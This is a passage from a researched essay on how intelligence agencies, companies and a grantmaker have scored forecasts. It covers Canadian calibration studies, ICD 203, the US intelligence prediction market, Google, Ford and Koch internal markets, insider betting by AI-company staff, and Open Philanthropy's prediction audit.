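The CIA checked some of its early work, including its estimates on the Soviet Union from 1950 to 1957, but regular scoring remained rare. Mandel and Barnes give several reasons: analysts seldom state numbers, agencies do not routinely record how events turn out, and some officials may worry about what a scorecard would show.

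### Standards after Iraq

In 2004 the US Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in response to flawed intelligence before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq. The act required stricter quality standards. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees US intelligence agencies, set them out in 2007 in Intelligence Community Directive 203.

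Under the directive's nine standards, analysts should describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, address what matters to the reader, argue clearly, explain any change from earlier judgements, use visual material where it helps, and make accurate judgements. Evaluators grade a report on each standard as poor, fair, good or excellent. The directive later included a list of seven probability terms with numerical ranges, much as Kent had wanted.

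Eight of the nine standards concern how analysts reason and write, which an evaluator can judge on the day a report appears. The ninth, accuracy, takes longer to check, and its grade depends partly on whether the report identifies the factors behind its judgement. An agency could therefore earn high grades for years without anyone counting how often the events it called "likely" happened.

Evidence that the directive improved analysis is weak. *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts* (Manger and van der Weide, 2025) describes a critic who thinks the directive helped new and weak analysts but did little for experienced ones, and notes that he too had no solid data. The grades are also unreliable when only one person awards them. An earlier study found good agreement only when three people graded each report.

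### A Canadian division keeps score

Canada produced the fullest public record of how well an intelligence unit forecasts. It began as a quality check by Alan Barnes, who ran the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which serves the prime minister's department and other senior officials. Following Kent, he gave his analysts a fixed set of terms with a number for each, so that "very unlikely" meant 10% and "almost certain" meant 90%. The division included the numbers in internal drafts but removed them before sending reports to readers.

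Barnes was already recording how events turned out when he met David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency. Mandel recalls in the magazine Policy Options that he offered to do the statistical analysis.

Together they went through the division's reports from March 2005 to December 2011, written by 15 analysts, and found 3,881 judgements. Of these, 2,315 were forecasts that did not depend on another event happening first. The analysts had given no number to 372 of them because words such as "could" and "might" were too vague. Another 381 had outcomes that nobody could classify clearly, and 48 were excluded for other reasons, which left 1,514. Two experts from outside the division determined what had happened. As a check, both assessed the same 50 forecasts, and they agreed on 90%.

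The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their Brier score was 0.074. Discrimination was 76% of the outcome variance, compared with about 20% for the best experts in Tetlock's earlier study of political forecasting. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

Excluding a third of the forecasts could have made the analysts look more accurate than they were, since they may be vaguest when they know least. Mandel and Barnes tested this by putting the excluded forecasts back. The score worsened to 0.090 when they gave partial credit for unclear outcomes and to 0.097 when they treated each vague forecast as 50%, but both scores are still good.

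It is less clear how hard the questions were. In one published example, an analyst gives a 10% chance that either of two countries will decide to launch an offensive war within six months. In another, an analyst judges that distrust between a country and an armed group is almost certain to prevent a closer alliance. Both forecasts are that little will change, and the study did not compare the analysts with someone who always predicted that. The high outcome variance does not show that the questions were hard, because an analyst can word the same expectation as an event that will happen or one that will not.

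### Underconfidence and its correction

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. The typical gap between their stated probabilities and how often the events happened was about 11 percentage points on harder questions and 4 on easier ones. It was 7 points on questions that mattered more to policy and 4 on those that mattered less. Greater underconfidence on harder questions is unusual, since people are normally most overconfident on them.

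Mandel and Barnes think the analysts were careful because they had to defend their judgements to managers and sceptical officials. But few of the analysts' forecasts fell between 40% and 60%, so they were not just avoiding commitment by choosing probabilities near 50%.

The division's forecasts may also have been underconfident because each one reflected the views of the analyst, a manager and often several colleagues. When people with different evidence compromise, their forecast tends to be too close to 50%, which is why the Good Judgment Project moved its combined forecasts closer to 0% or 100%. Important questions probably involved more people, which could explain some of the extra underconfidence on them.

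Mandel and Barnes corrected the forecasts by extremising them. They replaced each probability p with

t = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where any value of a above 1 moves the forecast away from 50%. The best value was 2.2, which turns 75% into about 92%. Average miscalibration, measured as the square root of the calibration error, fell from 12.7% to 4.2%. Discrimination stayed the same, so the Brier score would fall from 0.074 to about 0.060.

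They also tried a version that a manager could apply by hand, which moved each forecast to another point on the division's own scale. For instance, a forecast of 60% became 75%, and one of 75% became 90%. This left miscalibration at 4.6%, almost as low as with the formula.

These figures probably overstate the benefit, because Mandel and Barnes used the same forecasts to choose the correction and to measure the improvement. They warn other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own records. Readers who have learned that a unit is too cautious in its forecasts may also be adjusting for this already, in which case the forecasts would be corrected twice.

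The version for use by hand also changes 10% to zero and 90% to 100%. That barely affects an average Brier score, but it could badly mislead someone considering a cheap precaution. The $10 million safeguard against a $1 billion loss was worth buying at any probability above 1%. If events that analysts rate at 10% happen 3% of the time, the original forecast would correctly lead someone to buy the safeguard, but the corrected forecast of zero would lead them to reject it.

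### Whether the scores reached the analysts

In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes collected a larger set of 3,622 Canadian forecasts and translated the analysts' words into numbers where they could. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, and the analysts were again underconfident.

This time the researchers looked for signs that the topics had been easy. The reports' most prominent conclusions were as accurate as the rest. Forecasts close to 0% or 100%, which should include the easiest questions, discriminated less well than the others. The analysts also clearly beat several guessing strategies, even when the researchers assigned 50% to every forecast too vague to score. These checks make it less likely that easy topics explain the analysts' skill, although near-certain forecasts leave little room for discrimination if almost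 all of them are near 0% or almost all are near 100%.

Only 2,013 of the 3,622 forecasts were clear enough to score. A policymaker would have had as much trouble as the researchers did in understanding the other 1,609.

The Canadian work shows that an agency can score its forecasts with modest resources, but not that scoring improved them. The 2014 study suggests that regular feedback might help analysts become bolder, and describes their caution as suited to a workplace without it. Barnes, as the manager, knew some of the results while the work was under way, and the numbers in the drafts reminded analysts what their words were supposed to mean. But neither study compares analysts' forecasts before and after they saw their scores, and the later data show underconfidence with no sign of correction. The analysts seem to have been good forecasters already, so the record is better evidence of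 existing skill than of learning.

### Careful reports and accurate ones

Directive 203 is based on the assumption that careful work produces better judgements. Manger and van der Weide tested this with reports that trainee analysts in the Netherlands Armed Forces wrote during a four-week course. The trainees used public sources to answer real security questions. The test used 105 of the 248 archived reports. Of the rest, 92 described a situation without predicting anything, and others lacked a probability or had deadlines that had not yet passed.

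The researchers graded each report from 0 to 3 on seven of the directive's nine standards, and the reports averaged 8.2 points out of 21. The researchers then searched news archives to find out what had happened, and converted the trainees' words into probabilities using the Dutch military's official scale. "Likely", for example, became 75%, the middle of its range from 60% to 90%.

More rigorous reports were more often right. In a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful prediction, the successful one would have the higher grade about three times in four. The link with the Brier score was weaker, with a correlation of −0.36 (negative because a lower Brier score is better). Four of the seven standards had no clear connection with the Brier score: describing sources, separating facts from assumptions, considering alternatives, and relevance to the reader.

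The 25 forecasts of 50% help explain the difference between the two results. The researchers left them out when they compared successes with failures. The reports with these forecasts had lower grades than the successful ones, and the events they forecast happened only 28% of the time. Many trainees apparently wrote "even chance" because they did not know, rather than because they found the evidence evenly balanced.

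The study cannot show that following the standards causes better forecasts. More capable trainees may both write more careful reports and predict better. Many of the events were also several years old, so the graders may have remembered how some turned out, and people tend to think better of reasoning that led to a good result. The trainees' average Brier score was 0.185, only slightly better than the roughly 0.2 that someone would have scored by knowing the base rate and giving it every time.

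Grading the process can still be useful, because an agency gets the grades at once but may wait a year for the outcomes. But if four of the seven standards don't predict accuracy, the agency also needs to score some forecasts to learn which parts of its process are worth the effort.

### The American prediction market

The United States also tried scoring forecasts against outcomes, separately from the directive. In 2010 IARPA and the office responsible for analytic standards opened a prediction market on the intelligence agencies' classified network. Employees traded points instead of money, to avoid conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts while it ran, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

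*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the market's accuracy with that of ordinary intelligence reports. The researchers posted 99 forecasts from 41 respected reports on the market as questions. The reports contained few numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied, with one to four analysts answering each question. The researchers compared each estimate with the market's price on the day the analyst made it.

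The market's forecasts were off by 30 percentage points on average, and the readers' interpretations of the reports were off by 42. Traders had newer information, since the questions were posted 13 to 237 days after the reports came out. But the market's advantage was smaller after long delays than after short ones, and we would expect the reverse if newer information explained it. The market was also more accurate than a second estimate in which the readers allowed for recent events.

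Neither the market nor the reports were well calibrated. Only 18 of the 99 events happened, but both sources made them seem much more likely. Among events with a market price of around 70%, about 27% happened. The published calibration figures imply that the market's discrimination was about 0.052 and its calibration error 0.047. The calibration error nearly cancelled the benefit of discrimination, so the market scored little better than someone who forecast 18% for every event. The reports had discrimination of about 0.023 and calibration error of 0.097, so they scored considerably worse than that constant forecast. Nobody knew the 18% in advance, but the comparison shows how much accuracy both sources lost by overestimating the chances that events would happen.

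The wording of the questions may be part of the cause. A typical report might warn that a country will be "more at risk" of widespread violence. In the researchers' example, this becomes a question about whether two groups will clash before a certain date, with at least 100 deaths in one week. An event defined that narrowly is less likely than the general violence the report describes, and a reader or trader may not lower the probability enough.

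### Mandel's objection

The comparison depends on whether five readers could work out what the reports meant without mixing in their own opinions. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, argues that they could not. The readers had to give their own forecast before reading each report and saying what it implied. Their own forecasts correlated with their interpretations at 0.52, and the readers whose own forecasts were most accurate also interpreted the reports in ways that made them look most accurate.

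He calculated Brier scores for every forecast in the study.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Reader's own forecast, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Reader's estimate of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| The same estimate, allowing for recent events | 0.238 |
| Reader's own forecast, after reading the report | 0.150 |

The readers' forecasts were about as accurate as the market's before they read the report and slightly more accurate afterwards, though the difference could be due to chance. Mandel concludes that the study had in effect compared the market with five analysts who were not trading on it. The study found no advantage for the market over individual analysts and could not establish how accurate the reports were.

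The correlation of 0.52 is not conclusive evidence of bias, because a well-informed reader and a well-informed report should agree fairly often even if the reader interprets the report perfectly. Stastny and Lehner partly avoided this problem by comparing readers of the same report. An unbiased reader whose own forecast was above average would be equally likely to interpret the report as above or below the average interpretation. Forecast and interpretation fell on the same side of their averages 61% of the time, so there was a modest bias.

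The readers' difficulty matters to policymakers. On 22 of the 83 questions that two or more readers answered, their interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points. These were experienced professionals reading some of the government's best work, more than sixty years after Kent's colleagues disagreed about "serious possibility". Even if the writers had accurate probabilities in mind, their words did not convey them.

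The reports did contain useful information apart from their forecasts. In 37 cases, a reader changed their forecast in the opposite direction from the one the report implied, and 32 of those changes improved the forecast. These readers seem to have trusted the report's account of what was driving events but rejected its conclusion. Stastny and Lehner suggest using crowds to estimate what will happen and written analysis to explain why.

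Mandel proposes a cleaner test, in which analysts working in the usual way and traders on the market would answer the same questions. Some analysts would use the official probability terms and others would give numbers. Even then, a difference between traders and analysts could have several causes, because traders choose their questions, revise their forecasts when they like and learn their results, and most analysts can't do any of these.

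### Why the market closed

The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint assessments, took responsibility for the market and later handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that their job was to develop new methods, not to run finished ones. Funding ended in 2020.

By then hardly anyone was using the results. One person whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market, or about two a year at most. The agencies also made little use of the methods from the IARPA tournament. They circulated the Good Judgment Project's training material, but none of the people interviewed knew of any attempt to put forecasts from its polls into a finished report.

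Between June 2021 and May 2022, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals, from regional analysts to ambassadors, who knew these projects. They sorted the answers under five possible obstacles, and one answer could count towards several.

| Obstacle | Interviewees who raised it (of 25) |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 14 |
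| Ignorance or doubt about the forecasts' accuracy | 12 |
| Platforms that were hard to use | 2 |
| Methods that were hard to understand | 2 |

Part of the bureaucratic politics was that no office had a duty to use the forecasts. As one interviewee put it, "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." The market also gave junior staff the same standing as senior staff and could create a record of who had been wrong. Another interviewee thought middle managers would be very apprehensive about this.

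Several people doubted that the forecasts were useful, even if accurate. One said that most important foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. In the cost–loss model, that is true unless the threshold for acting lies between those two figures, and nobody had asked officials what their thresholds were. Another person complained that supporters wanted to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". A former analyst admitted once thinking that the participants were bored and had no real job to do.

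Most interviewees who mentioned lack of interest thought one powerful supporter could overcome it. If a senior official asked to see the crowd's forecast, or it appeared in the president's daily briefing, analysts would have a reason to cite it. Fifteen of the 25 favoured requiring analysts to mention relevant crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others expected that analysts would resent such a requirement and comply only superficially.

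The interviews record opinions, and the main question was how to turn experimental forecasting projects into permanent programmes. People asked for a remedy tend to name removable obstacles, so the answers may understate the possibility that the product was not worth much to its users. Many interviewees also had earlier links with forecasting projects. Story fears that much of the forecasting community's emphasis on these obstacles is self-serving. He advises against most internal tournaments, even when an organisation's leaders are keen on them.

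Both explanations could be true. It is hard to interest senior officials in a market on narrow questions, and without their interest no office will pay to improve the questions.

### Cosmic Bazaar and INFER

Britain started a government forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020, the year the American market lost its funding. In the United States, a public site called INFER replaced CSET-Foretell and later moved to RAND. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, gave Cosmic Bazaar and INFER a chapter each in its forecasting report. It asked whether Cosmic Bazaar was a model for success and presented INFER as the future of American forecasting.

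INFER only partly replaces the old market, because it is open to the public and its forecasters cannot use classified information. Of the 18 interviewees who told Samotin and colleagues which kind of platform they preferred, nine wanted only an unclassified one, six wanted both kinds and three wanted only a classified one. An open platform can attract more forecasters and share its results more widely, but it is easier for a hostile government to manipulate.

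Other governments have also become interested in forecasting. For *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies*, Ingber interviewed Adam Siegel, whose company Cultivate Labs wrote software for the American prediction market. They discussed Cosmic Bazaar, Swedish forecasting in support of Ukraine, and Japanese forecasting about the politics of the Moon. Siegel sells these systems, so he knows them unusually well but is unlikely to be neutral about them.

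There is little public evidence about how much officials now rely on Cosmic Bazaar or INFER. A large number of forecasts on a platform would not show that officials rely on it, since the American market collected 190,000 forecasts and still had almost no effect on intelligence reports.

### Effects on policy

None of this work documents a policy decision that a scored forecast changed. In most cases the forecasts could hardly have changed one, because the numbers never reached a decision-maker. The Canadian division removed its probabilities before sending out its reports, and the Dutch trainees wrote for imaginary customers. The American market's forecasts did reach some finished reports, but nobody has published an account of what readers did with them. One person interviewed by Samotin and colleagues advised supporters to collect examples of accurate forecasts that had influenced senior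 officials, and thought a few would persuade analysts more than any rigorous study of accuracy. Supporters presumably don't have many such examples, or they would have used them already.

Mandel argues that even small gains in accuracy easily justify spending millions, because intelligence failures can cost billions or trillions. A $10 million forecasting programme meant to help prevent a $10 billion failure pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that failure by 0.1 percentage points. But if the responsible official has only a 1% chance of seeing the forecast, seeing it must lower the chance of failure by 10 percentage points for the programme to break even. An agency in that position would gain more by getting its existing forecasts to the right people than by making them slightly more accurate.

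## Prediction markets inside companies

A forecast should reach decision-makers more directly in a company than in an intelligence agency, because the forecasters and decision-makers have the same employer. Prediction markets also seem well suited to bringing out bad news that employees are reluctant to report. An engineer who knows that a project will be late may not want to tell the manager in charge of it, but might be willing to bet on the delay.

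The first trials were small. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, a 2021 review by Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, quotes earlier research on markets at Siemens and Hewlett-Packard with 20 to 60 traders. At Siemens, traders were sure that a software project would miss its deadline while the company's planning tools still suggested it could finish on time. At Hewlett-Packard, traders forecast printer sales more accurately than the company's usual process did. Intel also tried a market to forecast its own sales.

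### Three designs

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) provides the most detailed evidence. It studied larger markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a private American company that makes fuels, chemicals and building materials. The version published in 2015 calls Koch "Firm X". Cowgill was not a neutral observer, because he had helped to start Google's market while he worked there.

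| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Marketing, engineering and design staff | 58 chosen employees |
| People who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Average trades per person | 48 | 10 | 220 |
| Main subjects | Quarterly objectives | Weekly sales, appeal of new features | The economy, commodity prices, politics |
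| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Raffle for several $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |

Google's market covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly objectives, such as launching a product on time or reaching a certain number of Gmail users. A third of the questions were just for fun, to attract traders. *Google Gets Answers as Staff Bets on GMail, `Star Wars' Success* (Harrison, 2008) mentions one about the quality of a new Star Wars film.

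For a question about the number of Gmail users, an expert divided the possible answers into five ranges that seemed equally likely. Each range had a contract, which traders bought and sold with play money called Goobles, and the contract for the correct range paid one Gooble. Anyone could buy a full set of five contracts for one Gooble, since exactly one of them would pay. If other traders were offering a total of 1.10 Goobles for the five, a trader could buy a set, sell all the contracts and keep 0.10. Trades like this pushed the probabilities implied by the five prices back towards a total of 100%.

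Ford and Koch used software that would trade with anyone at any time, so nobody had to wait for a colleague who wanted the opposite bet. It followed a rule devised by the economist Robin Hanson. For a yes-or-no question, a trader who moves the price from p to r gains

- b ln(r/p) if the event happens
- b ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it does not

where b is a number that the organiser chooses to set the size of the stakes, and a negative gain is a loss. This is the logarithmic score for r minus the logarithmic score for p, multiplied by b. If b is 100, moving the price from 50% to 70% wins 34 points if the event happens and loses 51 if it doesn't. Someone who believes 70% expects to gain about 8 points, and would expect less from stopping at any other price.

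Google gave traders raffle tickets in proportion to their winnings, so they didn't need to take wild risks to come first. The prizes were worth about $25 to $100 per active trader. Koch publicized its top traders, which could have encouraged exaggerated forecasts, as prizes for rank tend to do, but its prices were the best calibrated of the three companies.

### How accurate the prices were

Ford provides the most demanding comparison, because it already had a professional forecaster, who predicted weekly sales of six models 11 days before each week began. Over 13 weeks, the market's forecasts, taken just before the expert's, had about 25% lower squared error, so their typical error was about 14% smaller. The p-value was 0.104, so chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten even if the two were equally accurate. The comparison covered only 78 forecasts, and a bad week for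 car sales could have made all six of that week's forecasts less accurate.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz also calculated the best way to combine the two forecasts, with a weight of 0.67 on the market's and 0.38 on the expert's. The expert therefore still knew something that the traders did not, and Ford would have done better to use both forecasts than to replace one with the other.

Carmakers use sales forecasts unusually directly, to plan production and order parts. Standard inventory formulas set spare stock in proportion to the typical forecast error, so 14% smaller errors would allow roughly 14% less spare stock. The company could benefit without any manager changing their mind. But the study measured the forecasts and not Ford's spare stock, so it does not establish that Ford saved any money.

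Google and Koch had no official forecasts of most of these quantities, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared prices from the market's first day with the judgement of whoever had set the ranges. At Google, this was typically a product manager. The market's squared error was 27% lower at Google and 8% to 9% lower at Koch, differences very unlikely to be due to chance. However, a product manager setting ranges for a game may not have tried as hard as Ford's forecaster.

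Prices were roughly well calibrated at both companies, but not in Ford's other market, where traders bet on whether a possible car feature would attract enough interest in a focus group at a given price. Traders overrated most features they priced below 70%, and the features that divided employees seem never to have attracted enough interest. The data cover only the first 15 days of that market, so the traders had little time to learn.

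### Google's optimism

Traders at Google overpriced the best outcomes for the company by about 10 percentage points on average. The error was about 24 points on whether projects would finish on time, which could easily change a decision. Suppose a manager adds staff to any project with less than a 60% chance of meeting its deadline. A project priced at 70% would get no extra staff, even if its real chance was 46%.

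Employees' mood affected prices too. After Google's shares rose by 2%, good outcomes traded 3 to 4 points higher, but the effect disappeared within two days. New employees were more optimistic than others. Google tells staff to set goals they will meet about 65% of the time, and newcomers may have been more optimistic because they mistook these goals for forecasts.

People working on a project, and their friends, made about 10% of the trades on it. They tended to be optimistic and, despite their inside knowledge, did not earn better returns than other traders. They may have hoped to impress management, or sincerely overrated their team. Experienced software engineers at headquarters, who probably knew a lot about other teams' projects, were less optimistic and made more money.

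The optimism bias in Google's market had essentially disappeared by the end of the period. More experienced traders bet against it, which suggests that people learned. But traders who had done badly were also more likely to leave, which would have improved the prices even if nobody had learned. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), a study of the same market, found that people who sat within a few feet of each other traded alike. The market therefore had fewer independent opinions than its 1,465 traders would suggest.

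### A goal missed six times

Google showed the market's prices on the home page of its internal website, and they may once have changed a decision. For six quarters in a row, the company had set a goal of hiring a senior executive to lead an important new project, and had missed it. Another executive told a company-wide meeting that the betting on this goal had been "extremely harsh". Management had since looked into the problem, changed its plans for the new team and made some hard decisions about what kind of candidate it wanted. Google met the goal that quarter.

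The story shows that senior people saw the prices and were willing to discuss them in front of the staff. It is weaker evidence that the prices caused the change. Management already knew that it had failed six times and might have changed its plans anyway. If the market did help, it may have done so by embarrassing people, which a staff opinion poll could also have done. Google had wanted the market to give management information and to show employees which goals management cared about, and the second purpose does not depend on accurate prices.

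A forecaster can also score badly because the company acted on their warning. Someone who gave the hire a 10% chance that quarter would have received a Brier penalty of 0.81 once the company made the hire, even if 10% was the right probability had the company carried on as before. An organisation that wants warnings from its staff needs to record when it acts on one, or it will penalise the people who gave it.

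Traders could also try to make their forecasts come true, for instance by delaying a project after betting that it would be late. Critics raised this problem in mfro's discussion thread *The death and life of prediction markets at Google*. Dan Schwarz, who had founded Google's second market, replied that people who had studied corporate markets had found no evidence of manipulation. Google's prizes were also too small to make sabotage worthwhile.

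Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to test the market's influence by randomly choosing which objectives would have a market and seeing whether Google met more of those. They gave up after calculating that there were so few suitable objectives that they could detect only an implausibly large effect. Few companies have run a market as big as Google's.

Ford reported a second case in 2011, when it announced that it had decided against a Ford-branded bike carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner because of trading in its features market. That market was the least accurate in the study, but it mostly overrated features, so a low price still suggested little interest. Ford also showed every feature to a focus group and combined the result with the market's forecast, so the market may only have confirmed what the focus groups said.

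### Why companies gave the markets up

Yagudin and colleagues name 27 large organisations that have used prediction markets, including Goldman Sachs and Nokia. Most tried them only briefly. Hewlett-Packard's market seems to have ended when its partnership with Caltech academics did, and Google's first market ended after its main supporters left the company. Yagudin and colleagues, who were advising the lending company Upstart, say they are much more certain that markets fail to catch on than they are about why.

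One likely reason is the shortage of good questions. For a question to be worth asking, employees must know something useful about it, managers must be unsure what to do, and everyone must be able to agree later on what happened. Employees know something useful about the number of Gmail users, and everyone can agree on the figure later, but managers may have no decision that depends on it. Story's complaint that tournaments drift towards narrow questions applies here too. Somebody also has to write, check and settle every question.

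Confidentiality rules out many of the questions that would otherwise qualify. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, said in an interview quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that Google would have liked to estimate the probability that an acquisition would go through. But anyone who saw the market price would have inside information, which could break the rules on trading in Google's shares. For the same reason, Google ran no markets on the objectives that mattered most to its share price, such as revenue from advertising auctions. Koch had less of a problem because it asked about events outside the company.

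The benefits may also have been too small to notice. Yagudin and colleagues suggest that a market could make decisions 20% better without anyone realising, and that the company might then drop it after a trial. This is plausible, since a modest improvement can be hard to detect even in a trial with thousands of decisions. But supporters could use the same argument to excuse any market that seems not to work. Against the markets, the reviewers point out that employees change jobs, so if one company had found its market extremely useful, its rivals would probably have heard about it.

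They advised Upstart against a general internal market, though they thought one might be useful in limited cases, such as forecasting the wider economy. They also doubted that early successes would carry over, because the Siemens and Hewlett-Packard markets had beaten the planning methods in use about 20 years earlier. Companies now have much better software for predicting sales and deadlines.

### Google's second market

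Google tried again in 2020, when Schwarz and colleagues launched a market called Gleangen. Schwarz and Taylor (2021) report in *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* that more than 10,000 employees had made over 175,000 predictions by the end of 2021. Subjects included COVID-19, engineering milestones and new technologies. Any employee could propose a question, and moderators rewrote the unclear ones. Traders competed for play money and a place on the leaderboard, and successful traders could place larger bets, which gave them more influence over the price.

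Schwarz and Taylor call the market fairly accurate on its first 200 yes-or-no questions. Their article promotes Google's cloud services. Astral Codex Ten noticed a gap between the prices and the results, but the graph lacked labels, so it was hard to tell whether traders were over- or underconfident. The employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten had seen no sign that executives paid much attention to the market. Its most popular use seemed to be predicting when everyone would have to return to the office.

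That was a real decision for the employees concerned, who might have been choosing where to live. But Google had not set up the market to inform any decision its executives had to make. Gleangen had moderators, thousands of willing traders and modern software, so a lack of these cannot explain why executives used it so little.

The market's popularity did not depend on such use. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's biography page *Daniel Schwarz*, it eventually had more than 15,000 users, with over 1,000 trading each month. In Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026), Schwarz describes it as Google's current market and says he filled it with entertaining questions at the start, as the founders of Google's first market had done.

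In the discussion thread, he concludes that companies should ask forecasting questions about their competitors. Forecasts about a rival's project mostly spare managers the office politics that come with forecasts about an internal one, and employees have fewer ways to influence the result. But employees also have less private knowledge of a rival, so the company gives up much of what an internal market was supposed to offer. Yagudin and colleagues cite a review which found that experimental markets absorb public information much better than private information, so the company may lose less than it seems.

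### Did managers reject useful warnings?

Hanson thinks markets failed because they were too politically disruptive. A manager whose project misses its deadline can usually say that nobody saw it coming, but not if the market put the chance of finishing on time at 15% six months earlier.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management asked for a market to be closed or restricted after it forecast problems with a project. One of the projects, which they say they cannot name, became a famous failure. The executives in these cases had evidently seen the forecasts and disliked them enough to act.

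The executives may have had reasons for closing the market other than dislike of bad news. They may already have known about the problems, in which case the market would mainly have spread the news to everyone else and perhaps discouraged the people still working on the project. A price that pointed to the failure of a major product might also have been inside information, and the company would then have had to disclose it to shareholders or keep employees from trading on it. The project's famous failure does not show that closing the market was a mistake. To judge that, one would need to know what the executives could still have changed and how often such markets gave false alarms.

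Hanson's argument explains why a market on project deadlines would meet more opposition than one on the price of oil. Koch's market is consistent with this, since it covered outside events and ran for almost five years. But a senior manager in Koch's planning department started it, partly to teach colleagues to think in probabilities, and his support could explain its survival equally well. The argument also does not explain why executives made so little use of Gleangen's forecasts on subjects such as COVID-19, even though those forecasts threatened nobody's career.

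Someone could test the argument by checking, across many corporate markets, whether those that predicted bad news closed sooner than those that predicted good news. The four unnamed cases make it reasonable to believe that politics ended some useful markets, but not that every abandoned market was useful.

### Bets by the staff of AI companies

Google, one of the leading developers of AI, has had a large internal prediction market for years. Published accounts of the market, called Gleangen, do not describe any decision about AI that it influenced. More has been reported about employees who allegedly used their companies' secrets to bet on public prediction markets.

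OpenAI fired an employee in early 2026 for using confidential information "in connection with external prediction markets", according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not name the person or describe the bets. The data company Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious bets on OpenAI events since March 2023, from 60 accounts, according to the same report as excerpted in Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Unusual Whales looked for signs such as new accounts placing large bets, which don't prove that the bettors were insiders because a lucky or well-informed outsider could place the same bets.

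In May 2026 American prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with fraud and money laundering. They allege that he used confidential business information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). According to Fortune (2026), the bets were on what people were searching for on Google, so the case does not concern the company's AI. In *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), the law firm Debevoise advises companies to check whether their rules on confidentiality and personal trading cover prediction markets.

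If the allegations are true, they support one part of the case for internal markets, which is that employees can know things the public price does not reflect. They also show that an internal market can offer employees little by comparison, since the engineer's alleged profit is as much as Google's first market would have paid all its traders in 30 years.

Public betting also makes an internal market riskier to run. If thousands of employees at an AI company could see a 90% internal price on a model's release by a certain date, any of them could bet on that date in a public market and reveal the company's secrets without its consent. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, Polymarket and Kalshi have courted people with inside information because their bets make the prices more informative.

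A company could limit the danger by asking only people who already know the secret and scoring their forecasts privately. Koch's results suggest that a few dozen forecasters can be enough, but Koch's traders were predicting events outside the company. If an AI company asked about its own release dates, most of the people who already know the secret would be working on the project, and at Google the traders working on a project were the ones who leaned towards optimism.

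## A grantmaker that scores its own predictions

Most companies dropped their prediction markets within a few years, but Open Philanthropy has recorded forecasts about its grants for around a decade. The funder, a major source of money for AI safety, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, staff wanted to make explicit the predictions already implicit in their decisions and check their accuracy.

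The system may have lasted because it takes little effort. Investigators, the staff who recommend grants, fill in the optional table with any predictions they are willing to make, and Prieto says most predictions take them seconds or minutes. If a grant comes up for renewal, the investigator settles the old predictions while finding out how the first grant went. Each investigator's dashboard includes a margin of error, so someone with only a few settled forecasts won't read too much into the results.

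Some predictions are about the grantee, such as a 70% chance that it would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by 2018. Others are about the wider world, such as a 20% chance that researchers would test a COVID-19 vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers. A third kind depends on somebody's judgement. One investigator gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant, and another gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think the grantee's work "very good" after two years.

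### The 2022 audit

By March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were due. Staff had marked 743 of these as true or false. Those 743 had a Brier score of 0.217, somewhat better than the score of 0.25 from always saying 50%. Open Philanthropy also published how many predictions were true and false at each level of confidence.

| Stated probability | Settled forecasts | Share that happened |
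|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 63% |

The investigators were well calibrated, but they could not tell very well which events would happen. Their discrimination was only 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. These figures imply a calibration error of about 0.004, so even perfect calibration would have improved the score only to 0.213.

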